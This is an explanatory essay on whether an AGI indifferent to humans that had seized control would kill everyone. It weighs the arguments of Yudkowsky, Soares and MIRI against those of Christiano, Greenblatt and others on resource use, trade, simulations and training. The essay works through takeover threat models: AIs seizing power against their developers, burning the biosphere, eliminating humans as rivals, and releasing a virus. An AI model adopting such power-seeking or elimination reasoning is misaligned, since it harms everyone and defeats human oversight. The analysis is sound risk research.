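# Would an indifferent artificial general intelligence cause human extinction, and what could settle the question?

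## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Some researchers argue that an AGI that gave no weight to human survival and had the power to take control of the world would probably kill everyone. They think the deaths would be a side effect of the system pursuing some other goal, because it would take the energy, materials and space that people need to live. Other researchers think an AI in that position would probably leave at least some people alive, and others think nobody has shown that the danger is likely.

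The dispute took shape between 2008 and 2010, largely around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2008 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published a paper on AI and global risk, which a later strategy series, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, included in its short list of core readings. That November, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a long exchange of blog posts about how suddenly a machine could surpass its makers, which they later turned into a book. In October 2010 Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer who had held the title of director of research at the institute, published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, complaining that he had found no clear argument for the institute's position. Readers were also pressing the institute for reasons and numbers, and one of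 their posts, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, drew more than 500 comments. The dispute became public again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the company and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

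### Capabilities and outcomes

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in every important field, including strategy and engineering. An AI that could do the work of accountants, chemists and programmers about as well as good human professionals would be an AGI but not a superintelligence. Usage varies, though. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) reserves "AGI" for systems superior to people in virtually all cognitive capacities, and notes that such systems could also be called superintelligent.

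The difference matters because doing people's work and overpowering them are separate abilities, and the second may not require superiority in everything. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built his argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) around a more limited system. It must beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, persuasion or military strategy, but could be mediocre at much else. It must also make and carry out plans, and its model of the world must be accurate about what gaining power over humans would bring.

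Takeover means that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. This definition follows *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It excludes a human group that rules through AI systems it controls. It also excludes an AI that acquires its power by trading with humans and largely keeps its side of the deals, so an AI that came to own most of the economy through honest sales would not have taken over. A takeover could involve one system or many. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are at humanity's mercy even though no single human or institution rules the world.

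Extinction is the death of every human. A pandemic that killed 99% of eight billion people would not be extinction, because 80 million would survive. Redwood Research counts extinction from AI takeover only if it is complete within 300 years. Its unusual definition of death includes people whom an AI has altered, without their informed consent, into someone extremely different, but excludes people who agree to live on as digital copies. Its extinction figures therefore include some outcomes in which human bodies survive and leave out some in which none do.

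Suppose instead that an AI kept people fed and healthy on a reserve, with no say over anything important and no way to regain it. They would be disempowered but not extinct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring that influence, and says it could coincide with material prosperity. The paper lists irreversible collapse separately, as an outcome in which some people may survive but humanity permanently loses the ability to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.

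Much of the literature groups all these outcomes under "existential catastrophe", which roughly means a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An argument for existential catastrophe therefore doesn't establish extinction, which Sienicki and Sienicki say needs a separate argument. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why efforts to intervene, survive and adapt would all fail.

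### Indifference, hostility and slight care

An agent pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals because they help achieve the final ones. An indifferent AI gives human survival no weight, for or against, among its final goals. A chess program is indifferent in this sense, but it is harmless because it can only play chess. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would cooperate with people as long as it expected to calculate more decimals that way, and would turn against them once it expected to calculate more in a world without them.

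A hostile AI has people's deaths among its final goals. It would use resources to find the last survivors in a bunker, whereas the pi-calculator would do so only if the survivors threatened its work or their matter was worth collecting. Hostility plays a small part in the argument, although it dominates films about AI. Redwood Research considers it a possible by-product of training, in which humans feature heavily, but thinks it unlikely.

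The difficult case is an AI with slight care, which values human survival but ranks it far below most of its other goals. Such an AI might protect humans if doing so took little effort, just as someone who would never drive across town to save a spider may still carry one outside.

Indifference, hostility and slight care can be placed on one scale. Let *w* be the value an AI places on human survival, as a fraction of the value of everything else it could achieve, and let *c* be what it would give up by keeping people alive, measured in the same way. In the simplest case, the AI spares people if *w* is greater than *c*. Strict indifference means that *w* is zero, hostility that it is negative, and slight care that it is just above zero. Redwood Research estimates that sparing people would take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs in control could eventually reach, because it would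 probably delay their industrial expansion by less than a month. If that is even roughly right, a very small difference in goals would decide whether people survive. An AI with *w* at one in a million would keep them alive, while an AI with *w* at exactly zero would not give up even that small amount to do so.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached the same conclusion in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares of MIRI. Christiano wrote that when sparing people takes so little, even tiny preferences for or against human survival would outweigh the incidental effects of grabbing resources. The comparison is simplest for deaths from industrial expansion. If an AI was still fighting for control, leaving people alive might put it at a serious disadvantage, and a small *w* would then protect them much less.

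Reasons to spare people can also come from outside an AI's own goals. Another party might offer it something in exchange for keeping humans alive, or it might expect to meet such a party later. A small motivation is any very small reason to keep humans alive, whatever its source, so an AI whose final goals are indifferent to humans can still have one. Redwood Research accepts that all humans would die if AIs had effectively all power and no motivation to keep them alive, but it specifies that this means the AIs have neither care for humans nor an external incentive to spare them. People who agree that "an indifferent AI would kill everyone" may not have noticed whether they are also assuming that the AI has no outside incentives.

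The argument relies largely on two theses from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It concerns what is possible in principle, not how easy a given combination would be to build. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources, better technology and their own survival. Bostrom concludes that even the pi-calculator would often have reason to acquire resources without limit and to eliminate potential threats. He credits the idea behind this thesis to Stephen Omohundro's 2008 papers.

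### From the conditional claim to a forecast

The question is whether everyone dies if an indifferent AI is in control. It is conditional, so someone can confidently answer yes and still think the situation will never arise. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* assumes that the AI is indifferent. In the discussion below the post, he grants that his answer does not by itself show that people will probably die from AI. One would also have to show that AI is unlikely to care about them.

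A forecast needs a chain of probabilities, each conditional on everything before it:

P(extinction by this route) = P(someone builds AGI) × P(it takes control, given that someone builds it) × P(it is indifferent, given that it takes control) × P(everyone dies, given all of that)

Suppose that Anna and Boris, who are invented, as are their numbers, fill in the chain for the same period.

| | Anna | Boris |
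|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI | 90% | 60% |
| It takes control | 50% | 3% |
| It is indifferent | 80% | 20% |
| Everyone dies | 90% | 90% |
| **Product** | **32.4%** | **0.324%** |

Anna and Boris agree completely about what an indifferent AI in control would do, but their forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred. Most of the gap comes from takeover, which Anna thinks is nearly seventeen times as likely as Boris does. If she persuaded him that such an AI would have every reason to use the biosphere, and this raised his 90% to 100%, his forecast would rise only from 0.324% to 0.36%.

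The conditions also change what each number refers to. If an AI has seized power against its developers' intentions, that is already evidence about its goals. Indifferent systems may therefore be a good deal more common among AIs that take over than among AGIs in general, and evidence about well-behaved AIs bears more directly on the chance of takeover than on the motives of an AI that succeeds.

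Carlsmith estimated probabilities for a chain of this type with six links and a deadline of 2070. He gave a 65% chance that it will become possible and affordable to build the systems he describes, and an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40% chance that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. He then gave a 65% chance that some deployed systems will seek power and do enormous damage, a 40% chance that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His chain has no link for indifference or extinction, so his figure cannot be used as the product that Anna and Boris were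 calculating.

Estimates that start from takeover need similar care. Redwood Research puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% if misaligned AIs, meaning ones that go badly against their developers' intentions, take over. That figure averages over AIs with every sort of motive, including some that care about people a little or a lot. It is therefore consistent with what Redwood accepts in the same notes, that people would almost certainly die under an AI with no reason of any kind to keep them alive.

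Other routes to extinction add to the total risk. A hostile AI could cause it, and so could an AI that cared slightly about people but killed everyone to win control. People could also cause it without an AI takeover. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats accidents and misuse as a separate pathway, and gives the example of AI systems that help someone create new and highly lethal pathogens. Critch (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the cases by intent. Either nobody meant to kill everyone, or a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself did. Some scenarios fit several of these classes, so Critch suggests assigning each scenario to the first class it fits. This makes the classes mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added.

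The parts of the sum depend on one another, however. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current techniques for making AI systems pursue their users' goals plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, since a system that reliably does what its operators want will also do so for operators with terrible aims. Work that lowers the chance of an indifferent AI being in control could therefore raise the chance that a person or government causes human extinction on purpose.

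## The argument that indifference is enough to kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would kill people if it simply had no reason to keep them alive. Soares sets out the argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

The argument has four premises:

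1. The AI gives human survival no weight, and nobody else offers it a reason to spare people.
2. It can always pursue its goals a little better with more energy, matter or security.
3. It is strong enough to take what it wants.
4. It gains more than it loses by taking what people live on, or by removing people as a threat.

Anyone who asks what an indifferent AI in control would do has already granted all or most of the first premise and all of the third. The second needs its own defence. Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* depends on the second premise, and he calls it an "implicit lemma" that some superintelligence would use all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. Most of Soares's post defends the fourth.

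One common objection is that space holds far more energy than Earth, so the AI could leave people alone and mine asteroids. Soares replies that the AI can take energy from both. For him, the only question is whether the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to extract. Someone with a salary of $100,000 will still pick up a $20 note if bending down takes less than $20 worth of effort.

### The biosphere and the Sun

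Soares gives three routes to extinction. In the first, the AI uses living things as fuel, as animals do when they eat. He recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, but said he had not done the calculation for years. The figure remains unchecked.

The ten-day figure for the energy stored in the biosphere implies a lot of living matter. Averaged over day, night and all latitudes, about 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre at the top of the atmosphere, which is 29 megajoules a day, or 290 megajoules in ten days. Dry plant matter releases about 18 megajoules per kilogram when it burns, so every square metre of Earth would have to hold about 16 kilograms of it. A dense forest might hold that much, but deserts and open ocean don't, so the ten-day figure is probably too high. If it is a ceiling, the biosphere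 stores at most as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in ten days.

Earth catches very little of what the Sun gives off. By the time sunlight gets here it has spread over a sphere whose radius is the distance *d* between the Sun and Earth. Earth blocks a disc of radius *R*, so its share is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

With *R* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Ten days is 864,000 seconds, and that share of it is 0.0004 seconds. The Sun therefore takes less than a thousandth of a second to give off as much energy as the biosphere could hold. Even if Soares's figure were a hundred times too low, the Sun would need only 0.04 seconds.

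An AI that already controlled the Sun's output would therefore gain almost nothing by burning forests. The fuel would be more useful earlier, before the AI had that control. Humanity uses about 18 trillion watts, and ten days of the sunlight reaching Earth would supply that for roughly 250 years. Soares argues that an early boost could speed up the AI's thinking, engineering or space probes, letting it reach galaxies that would otherwise pass out of range as the universe expands. Even a tiny gain of this kind would give a strictly indifferent AI enough reason to burn the forests.

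In Soares's second route, the AI kills everyone by cutting off Earth's sunlight, without attacking anyone directly. A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of collectors around a star that captures most of its light. If an AI built one inside Earth's orbit, or took the Sun apart, Earth's surface would freeze within months.

Yudkowsky argues that the AI would not leave a gap for Earth just because it could easily spare the sunlight. He was answering effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and often say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He calculates that the AI would give up 4.54 parts in ten billion of its income by leaving the gap. The same share of $170 billion, his figure for the wealth of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, is $77.18, and he points out that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he wouldn't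 miss it. The AI's true share would be somewhat larger, because the Sun is a wide disc and a gap in a shell close to it would also let out light that misses Earth.

Yudkowsky intends the comparison narrowly. Arnault could spend $77 on a fancy cookie if he wanted to, but Yudkowsky says that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Even if Arnault gave $77 to things at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more things than that he could spend it on. The comparison is a good answer to people who infer from the size of the solar system that the AI will be generous, but it is no evidence about what the AI will want, and plenty of rich people do give money to strangers.

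Yudkowsky also points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI that cared about people could keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system than ours.

### Rivals and waste heat

In Soares's third route to extinction, the AI kills people because they are a threat. People who had built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, which might be able to compete with the first. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than making every piece of infrastructure safe against any future rival, or monitoring clever people who were trying to evade it.

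A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every human would use few resources compared with the human's body. The AI could also destroy the world's chip factories and data centres, since people can't build a superintelligence without computers. Fear of rivals is therefore a stronger reason to kill people early on than later, because early on the AI might still lose to a newcomer and might not be able to police everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) nonetheless argues that an AI with an easy way to permanently eliminate all its rivals would probably use it.

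MIRI also describes a way an AI could kill everyone without building a Dyson sphere or fearing humans. If self-replicating machinery spread fast enough, its waste products and heat could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Energy use would have to double about 13 times from today's 18 trillion watts before it released as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun. Earth would then have to shed twice as much heat. A planet's absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it sheds, so Earth's would rise by 19%, taking the average surface temperature from about 15°C to about 70°C.

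To get there in three months, industry would have to double every week. That is extremely fast, but doubling once a year would still take only 13 years. The AI might move its factories into space before then, where they could shed heat more easily, but an indifferent AI would do so for its own convenience, not to protect people from the heat. Christiano, who disputes much of Soares's case, also thinks the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

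Soares calls the outcome overdetermined because any one of these three routes would be enough. But a single motivation in the AI could block them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each route independently has an 80% chance of killing everyone. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If there is also a 50% chance that the AI has some small motivation that would stop all three, the total falls to 49.6%, and adding more routes that the same motivation would stop could not raise it above 50%.

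The argument also has difficulty accounting for the last survivors. A few hundred people in a deep shelter with a nuclear reactor might live for years after the surface froze. The argument applies to them only if they might still build a rival AI, or if the AI eventually uses Earth's crust as well as its sunlight.

### Whether the AI would trade with people

Many people object that an AI would do better by trading with humans than by killing them. They usually appeal to David Ricardo's 1817 law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two invented countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

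| | Time for 10 hot dogs | Time for 15 buns | 30 of each without trade | 30 of each with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But a hot dog takes as long to make as 2.25 buns in Freedonia and 1.5 buns in Sylvania, so both countries gain by trading at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Compared with making all its own food, Freedonia saves one hour of work and Sylvania saves five.

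Yudkowsky accepts all of this, but objects that the calculation assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. It also ignores the land and food that Sylvanians use and Freedonia could use instead. If Freedonia could seize Sylvania's land without a fight, and the land saved it three hours of work, it would need 23 hours instead of the 25 it needs with trade. A purely selfish Freedonia would therefore take the land.

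More generally, let *g* be what the stronger party gains from trade, *r* what it could make from the weaker party's land, energy and matter, and *k* what it would lose by seizing them. A selfish party trades only if *g* is greater than *r* − *k*. Comparative advantage means that *g* is not negative, but it doesn't limit *r*. If the stronger party is a superintelligence in control, *k* is small, and *r* grows as its technology improves. Yudkowsky says it would be odd if people could turn $77 worth of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could.

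Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI all use horses as their example. According to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), a mature American farm horse needed about three acres of cropland a year for its feed. The land used to feed horses and mules peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915, and their number on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. Tractors then replaced them, and by 1960 the remaining animals needed only 5 million acres. Farmers had turned the rest over to crops for people. Horses could still pull a plough as well as before, but their work no longer justified the land needed to feed them.

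Horses did not die out, though. Olmstead and Rhode cite a survey that counted 5.3 million in the United States in 1999, and Soares says the remaining horses are there because some people like having them around. The population figures also don't show how many horses were killed and how many died of old age without being replaced. They are good evidence that a population can collapse when its work is no longer worth the cost of keeping it, but to conclude that it would go extinct, one must also assume that nobody is fond of the animals.

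*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's model also assumes each side can refuse to trade and live off its own produce, so it trades only when it gains. Horses never had that choice, so the post concludes that comparative advantage never applied to them. It adds that a conqueror sometimes takes both the land and the labour. On that view, an AI that still had a use for human work might enslave people instead of killing them. An earlier post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, concludes that the AI will trade with people who already have guarantees against seizure, and that comparative advantage gives everyone else no extra security.

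Even if the AI respected property, people's wages might not buy enough food. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) uses a standard economic model in which output is *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is *aAL*ᵃ⁻¹*K*ᵇ. Because *a* is less than 1, the wage falls as the number of workers grows. If *a* were 0.6 and capital and technology stayed the same, a thousandfold increase in workers (nearly all of them AIs) would cut wages by about 94%.

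Barnett expects both to grow and thinks this could hold wages up for many years. But he expects that technological progress will eventually slow and that shortages of land and energy will push wages down. He guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He does not predict starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare or charity. Nobody could count on any of these if an indifferent AI had taken over.

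Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that wages converge to the value of the computing power it would take to do the same work, while labour's share of total income falls to zero. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that average wages would be higher after AGI than before it if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. That condition excludes the kind of scarcity that counted against horses, because it assumes that land and energy, which people need and computers can also use, are not scarce.

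Another post, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, argues that people are unlikely to share the fate of horses. People are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialise, and since they own the AIs, they will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make. The second reason no longer holds if the AIs take over. The post also accepts that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that they will have enough to eat.

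The most direct challenge comes from an economist who grants that the AI is both indifferent and overwhelmingly strong. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks how such an AI would treat people who couldn't escape it. In each period it can steal everything or levy a tax that leaves people enough to keep producing. Let *S* be what it gets by stealing in the first period, *s* the smaller amount it can steal in each later period because people have cut back their production, and *T* the tax. Its patience, *δ*, is the fraction of a gain's value that remains if the gain comes one period later. It prefers taxing to stealing if

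*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5. The AI then prefers to tax if *δ* is at least 0.74. When *δ* is 0.9, taxing forever is worth 300, compared with 145 for stealing. Thompson expects a digital AI to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan, and concludes that it would behave like a rational autocrat.

This model, however, assumes that the AI can't replace people. Suppose it could clear them away and use their land for machines that bring in a net 40 per period. At the same level of patience, that would be worth 400, and a more patient AI would gain even more. Thompson assumes that human output stays worth having, because the AI's computing power would have better uses than mundane production. Soares expects the reverse, because a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that doesn't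 have to be paid. They disagree about whether people would remain the cheapest way to do any work once the land and energy they use are counted. Soares's view looks stronger for an AI that can build simple machines as easily as advanced ones. Thompson's may hold for a while before then, when factories and robots are still scarce.

### What the 2025 book adds

Soares's argument shows that people can't rely on an AI sparing them because they are unimportant or useful. It applies only to a truly indifferent AI, and Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. He expects such an AI to build an altered imitation of humanity, which he doesn't count as survival. He finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and he doesn't claim to be highly confident that humanity will stay out of an alien zoo.

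Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, tries to turn the conditional claim into a prediction. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, finds three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The review also identifies two premises that the book relies on but barely defends. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the ability to form its own long-term goals. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

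The reviewer finds the case for the AI's power convincing. MIRI makes a similar case in *The Problem*, where it asks readers to imagine the AI as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, and so do about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to plan carefully, run few tests and work with tiny, fast machines.

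The reviewer is less sure about the AI's goals. MIRI argues that training shapes what an AI does without reliably giving it the goals its developers intended, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar that no longer keeps them well fed. The reviewer was still uncertain after reading the book whether developers could shape an AI's goals well enough to keep people alive. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is instead about whether a superintelligence could answer questions honestly and have no long-term aims. Such a system would have no use for the Sun, so Soares's argument would not apply to it.

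*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also has to rule out an AI that cares about humans slightly. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, gives two central points, that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. Another page on the site, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, supposes for the sake of argument that an AI acquired a preference for "free people getting what they want", as one among millions or billions of preferences. The AI might then spend a billionth of the universe's resources on satisfying that preference.

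Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this would still go badly, because the AI's other preferences would distort it and because the phrase could mean so many things. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. They offer these as illustrations, not forecasts.

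The illustrations are better evidence that the future would not be good than that humans would die out. People trapped under the values of the 2020s would still be alive. For an AI that cares slightly about people to cause extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that it would edit or replace them so thoroughly that no human is left. They compare this to conservationists who would rid nature of parasites that cause agony if they could, but those conservationists would presumably leave most other species alone.

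## The argument that an AI in control would probably spare some people

Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt agree that AIs could take over and that billions of people might die if they did. Christiano puts the chance of billions of deaths, given a takeover, at about 50%. But neither expects most takeovers to kill everyone. Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths in September 2025, finds it implausible that extinction would be close to certain.

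The argument depends on how little an AI in control would give up by keeping people alive. If the sacrifice is small enough, almost any reason to spare them would be enough, and proponents think the AI would probably have one. The argument doesn't require people to be useful to the AI or able to resist it.

### What the AI would give up

In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing people would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its eventual resources. Nearly all of that gain would come from avoiding delay. Building industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, so an AI that kept Earth liveable would have to slow down, by closer to a month than a year. If AIs can build as fast as MIRI expects, he thinks the delay would be only hours or days. He calls the energy that the AI extracts from the biosphere in Soares's argument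 a rounding error by comparison.

The longer an AI delays its expansion into space, the more galaxies pass out of reach as the universe expands. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses three galaxies, or about one part in five billion of those within reach. A month's delay would then lose one part in 60 billion. The loss would be larger if alien civilisations were expanding towards us and claimed the space first. Matolcsi argues that the nearest such civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise one would have reached Earth already, and puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million. A month's delay would then lose at most one part in 1.2 billion. Both monthly figures fall within Christiano's range.

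Greenblatt describes how an AI could probably keep the delay from sparing people under a month. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, move people into them, and then continue expanding. It would pause only when environmental damage would otherwise kill people along the way. Leaving Earth intact and building more in space would probably delay the AI by less than a year.

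The survival Christiano and Greenblatt have in mind could therefore be grim. An AI with only a very small motivation to spare people might keep them in a bunker and boil the oceans. Acting on its concern would also take more resources if the AI cared as much about whales and chimpanzees as about people, because it would then have to preserve whole ecosystems. Greenblatt accepted this point when a commenter raised it, though he thinks it fairly natural for an AI to care more about people.

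Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on treating fictional characters well, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A billionth would be only $100,000 a year, roughly one professional's salary.

### Leftovers of training

The simplest source of a small motivation to spare people is the AI's training. Developers train AI systems on human writing and then reward them for behaviour that people like. An AI could have goals its developers never intended and still care a little about people. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and sees many ways it could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. He could be persuaded to lower his estimate of the chance that this happens to 50%, but not to 10%.

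Christiano also argues from humans, the one kind of intelligent mind we know well. According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* (2024), he thinks AIs could plausibly be somewhat nice to people the way people are somewhat nice to animals.

Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that human kindness depends on how humans live together. People can often tell who really cares about them, so those who sincerely care do better than those who only pretend to. Training might not reproduce this pressure, because an AI could earn its rewards by pleasing people without caring what happens to them. Christiano replies that training has its own pressures towards kindness, since developers have AIs imitate people, many of whom are kind.

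On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice, because many different motives could produce the same behaviour in training and then lead to different behaviour once the AI had far more options. They also suspect that developing a slight concern for almost everything one comes across is a human quirk, perhaps a result of peer pressure and our tribal past. These are good reasons not to infer from an AI's good behaviour that it cares about people, but they don't show that it wouldn't care at all. Showing that would require knowing how training forms goals, which neither side claims to know in any detail.

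### Trade with other powers

An AI that spread through space might meet other civilisations, some of which might offer it resources in exchange for keeping humans alive. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would then have a reason to keep some people, because it could make more paperclips from the resources it received than from those it used to shelter them.

A commenter on Redwood Research's notes gives this a 5% to 10% chance of saving anyone. The aliens would have to be kind in an unusually specific way, regretting that humans in particular no longer existed even if a trillion happy beings lived somewhere else.

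Another commenter doubts that the AI would keep people alive while it waited for a buyer. The commenter argues that it could instead scan their brains and store the data, which would suit collectors and scientists as well as altruists. It could rebuild the people later if a buyer insisted, and some buyers might prefer an untouched copy from the 2020s to people who had spent a million years in a shelter. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people regard as nearly as bad as death. He also thinks keeping people physically alive would take little more effort than scanning them, because the AI would have to round them up either way.

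The disagreement over scans affects the extinction figures. If an AI stored everyone's brain data and let their bodies die, every human would be dead in the ordinary sense, even if aliens bought the data and revived copies a billion years later. Nobody has detected an alien civilisation, so any estimate of what aliens would pay for is a guess.

### What other civilisations would reward

Two parties who can never communicate may still be able to cooperate if each can predict what the other would do. Philosophers and AI researchers call this acausal trade. The version that is easiest to follow uses simulations, and Matolcsi traces it to a message-board post by Rolf Nelson in 2007. It runs as follows:

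1. Some civilisation much like ours builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, and spreads through space.
2. It simulates many societies on the verge of building AGI, so convincingly that a young AI inside can't tell that its world is simulated.
3. If a simulated AI takes over but leaves the people alive and free, the simulators reward it with ten real planets. If it harms them, the most it can expect is a server to run on.
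4. An AI that has just taken over our world doesn't know whether it is in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to behave as the simulators would like.

Suppose that sparing people means giving up one planet, and let *p* be the chance that the AI is in a simulation of this kind. Sparing them is worthwhile for an AI that simply wants more planets if

10*p* > 1 − *p*

which is true whenever *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9%. The delay would lose an ambitious AI much more than a planet, so the simulators would have to pay more, but Matolcsi thinks a ten-millionth of a successful civilisation's resources would be plenty. He would also pay two planets to an AI that killed many people but permanently left some alive in freedom.

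Matolcsi quotes and answers several objections from Soares. Soares argues that if humanity's success depended on 75 coin tosses all going the right way, its chance would be about 1 in 40 billion trillion, and the few versions of humanity that succeeded would struggle to secure even one star for all those that failed. Matolcsi replies that the simulators need only come from a civilisation similar to ours, whose history might have diverged from ours 200 years ago and which might have become much better at cooperating. Soares also expects the survivors to have better uses for their planets. Matolcsi answers that many people alive today would give up planets for this purpose, though he worries that his own future self, once safe, might talk himself out of it.

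Commenters also objected that an AI that had won could run its own simulations, in which young AIs got no reward for mercy. If AIs win far more often than people do, they could run far more simulations, and a young AI would have little reason to expect that humans had made its world. An AI might also dismiss the whole argument, as many shrewd people would. Matolcsi concedes this, and claims only that the argument is a strong case against putting the chance that an AI kills literally everyone above 80%.

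Christiano mentions a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds. An AI might reason that distant minds that think like it will tend to make similar choices. If it treats a weak civilisation well, that is evidence that those minds are also acting in ways that suit others, possibly including the AI. Christiano thinks this is enough to produce a tiny amount of care for anything that matters greatly to an evolved civilisation. Soares says the idea has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely.

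### Why people might die anyway

An AI that cares only slightly about people would spare them only while doing so takes few resources. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is war between AIs. A few days' head start makes almost no difference to AIs as a group, but it could decide which of them ends up with most of the resources. An AI fighting an equal might strip Earth of its resources to win, even if it would rather have kept people alive.

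Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the danger that worries Christiano most largely disappears, and an AI with even a small motivation to spare people would be more likely to do so. People are therefore more likely to survive a sudden takeover than a slow, contested one, provided the winner has any reason to spare them.

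Weak AIs might also kill more people than strong ones. Christiano suggests that they might threaten people to make them back down, then carry out the threats. They might also find it hard to be sure people were harmless without killing them. Some commenters on Redwood Research's notes think this makes near-total extermination likely. One argues that a rogue AI with enough robots could make the rest of its plan much simpler by releasing an engineered virus.

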